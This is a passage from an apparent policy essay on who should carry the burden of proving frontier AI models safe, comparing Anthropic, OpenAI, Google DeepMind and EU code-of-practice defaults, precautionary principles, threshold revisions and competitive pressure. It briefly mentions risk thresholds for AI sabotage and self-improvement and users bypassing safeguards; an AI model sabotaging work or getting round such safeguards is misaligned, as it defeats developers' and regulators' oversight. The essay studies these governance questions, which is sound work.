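| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model is unlikely to reach the threshold | It treats the threshold as crossed and adds safeguards | Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its reasoning about thresholds and remaining risk | No single default for all thresholds | The same two people, with outside review in some cases |
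| OpenAI | Which level the model has reached | In practice, it has added safeguards for the higher level | The company, with internal advice and board oversight |
| Google DeepMind | Whether the model has triggered an early warning | A warning leads to further assessment and a response | The company's own governance bodies |
| EU code of practice | The risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | It has to reduce the risks before it proceeds | The developer, under supervision by the EU's AI Office |

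The EU code comes closest to placing a legal burden of proof on developers, but signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them. A developer with a lenient criterion could meet its burden with weak evidence unless the AI Office challenged the criterion.

### Why developers should carry the burden

Developers have the evidence, or can get it much more easily than anyone else. They can test versions of a model that don't refuse requests, fine-tune them on expert examples, and check what was in the training data. A critic with an ordinary account can do none of this. If critics had to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer could prevent them from doing so by denying them access.

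This is a good argument for making developers produce evidence, but it doesn't settle who should have to persuade whom. A law could make the developer hand over every result and still require a regulator to show that the model is dangerous. The argument for giving developers the burden of persuasion too is that they create the risk and earn money from it, while most of the victims of a false negative would be other people. If someone has to lose out because of the uncertainty, it seems fairer for it to be the company that chose to build the model.

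The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle of 1998 goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Applied to AI, the Rio principle would allow a government to act on incomplete evidence about a model, while the Wingspread principle would not let the developer proceed until it had shown that the model was acceptably safe.

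### Proving a universal negative

Critics reply that developers cannot prove that no one will ever get a dangerous result from a model. If they had to prove this, no amount of testing would be enough, and they would have no reason to test.

The standard should be lower than proof, and the claim should be limited to named actors, budgets and periods. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly did this. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" ways of improving it, which it defined as techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The forecasts had to cover only the time until the next full round of tests.

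Team B might make the limited claim that, in the next six months, no group of up to five people without specialist training, spending up to 100,000 dollars and using the model through the developer's own service, will get appreciable help with the step. Evaluators can test this with stand-ins who have more money and better help than the claim allows, as Redwood Research proposes. They will still have to argue that their test would detect appreciable help if the model could give it, but they don't have to anticipate everything anyone might do.

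A limited burden can leave out the most dangerous actors, and a developer that chooses the limits has a reason to exclude them. Splitting the burden as English law does for self-defence would help. A regulator would name the actors that every developer must consider. A critic could then extend a developer's burden to another actor by producing specific evidence, such as signs that a well-funded group was trying to use models for this purpose, but not by raising vague worries about unknown attackers.

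A time limit is also much less useful for a model with public weights. Its developer should have to show that the model will be safe over a far longer period, or that it would be safe even after considerable improvement.

### The victims of precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because restrictions create risks of their own and the principle would therefore forbid the restrictions too. A restriction on Astra might keep an attacker from finding a flaw in a hospital's software, but it might also keep the hospital from finding and fixing the flaw first. In August 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opposed reserving powerful models for a select group and said that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available, according to Business Standard. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this view,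 since Fortune reports that it sees selling models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

Safeguards also have practical drawbacks. Anthropic concedes that its screening will inevitably block some legitimate requests and need extra computing power. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

These costs should be counted in the loss ratio, but they are a weaker objection to the defaults developers have used, which mostly required safeguards that developers can later remove. A targeted safeguard can also leave most users unaffected, and Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from parts of its screening. Sunstein's objection is stronger when the default is to withhold a model from everyone, or from nearly everyone who could use it for defence.

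A default can also become permanent because nobody revisits it. Once safeguards are in place, a developer may have little reason to pay for tests that would show they are unnecessary, especially if the users they inconvenience have no alternative. Setting a date by which the developer must review the safeguards would reduce this problem.

### Moving the threshold

If failing to rule out a capability has burdensome consequences, a developer may prefer to change what counts as the capability. Critics can find some support for this concern in Anthropic's record. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders, where the earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic would soon have to meet that standard for the first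 time.

The threshold for AI research changed more. Two weeks after its February 2026 statement about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published version 3.0, which replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one year. It revised the definition again in April and July. Under the July version, the threshold remains uncrossed if AI tools dramatically speed up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant.

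Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It narrowed the security standard because it thought misuse was more likely to come from users bypassing the safeguards than from employees stealing the weights. In July, it said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". It could also point out that the new sabotage threshold applies as soon as serious harm is plausible, which is earlier than the old AI research threshold applied. These explanations are sensible, and a policy that nobody could revise would soon be out of date.

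But as with the revised threshold for novel weapons, readers can't easily tell a better definition from one that is more convenient for the developer. One remedy is to apply changes that make a threshold harder to reach only to models whose testing begins after the change, while changes that make it easier to reach could apply immediately. Developers could still improve their policies, but they couldn't clear a model by changing the threshold after seeing its test results.

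### Competitors and judges

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments mainly because of competition. It argues that if one company pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead but lacks a strong safety argument. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if all of them can make strong safety arguments. In other situations it may still pause, but has not promised to.

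The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its promises to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Such steps are evidence of good intentions, but they don't replace a default, which tells people in advance what a company will do when its evidence is insufficient and stopping is expensive.

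The argument from competition is much weaker against a law that applies to every developer. Amodei himself now proposes one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five elements include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies with access like that of employees. Such a law would not reach every country, however, so some of the competitive pressure would remain.

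Under their own frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have to make the safety argument and also judge whether it is adequate, roles that a court would separate. A developer can therefore impose a strict burden on itself and then decide that it has met it. Anthropic accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. Until they do, an outside reviewer should at least be able to see the results that a developer relied on and publish a verdict that differs from the developer's.
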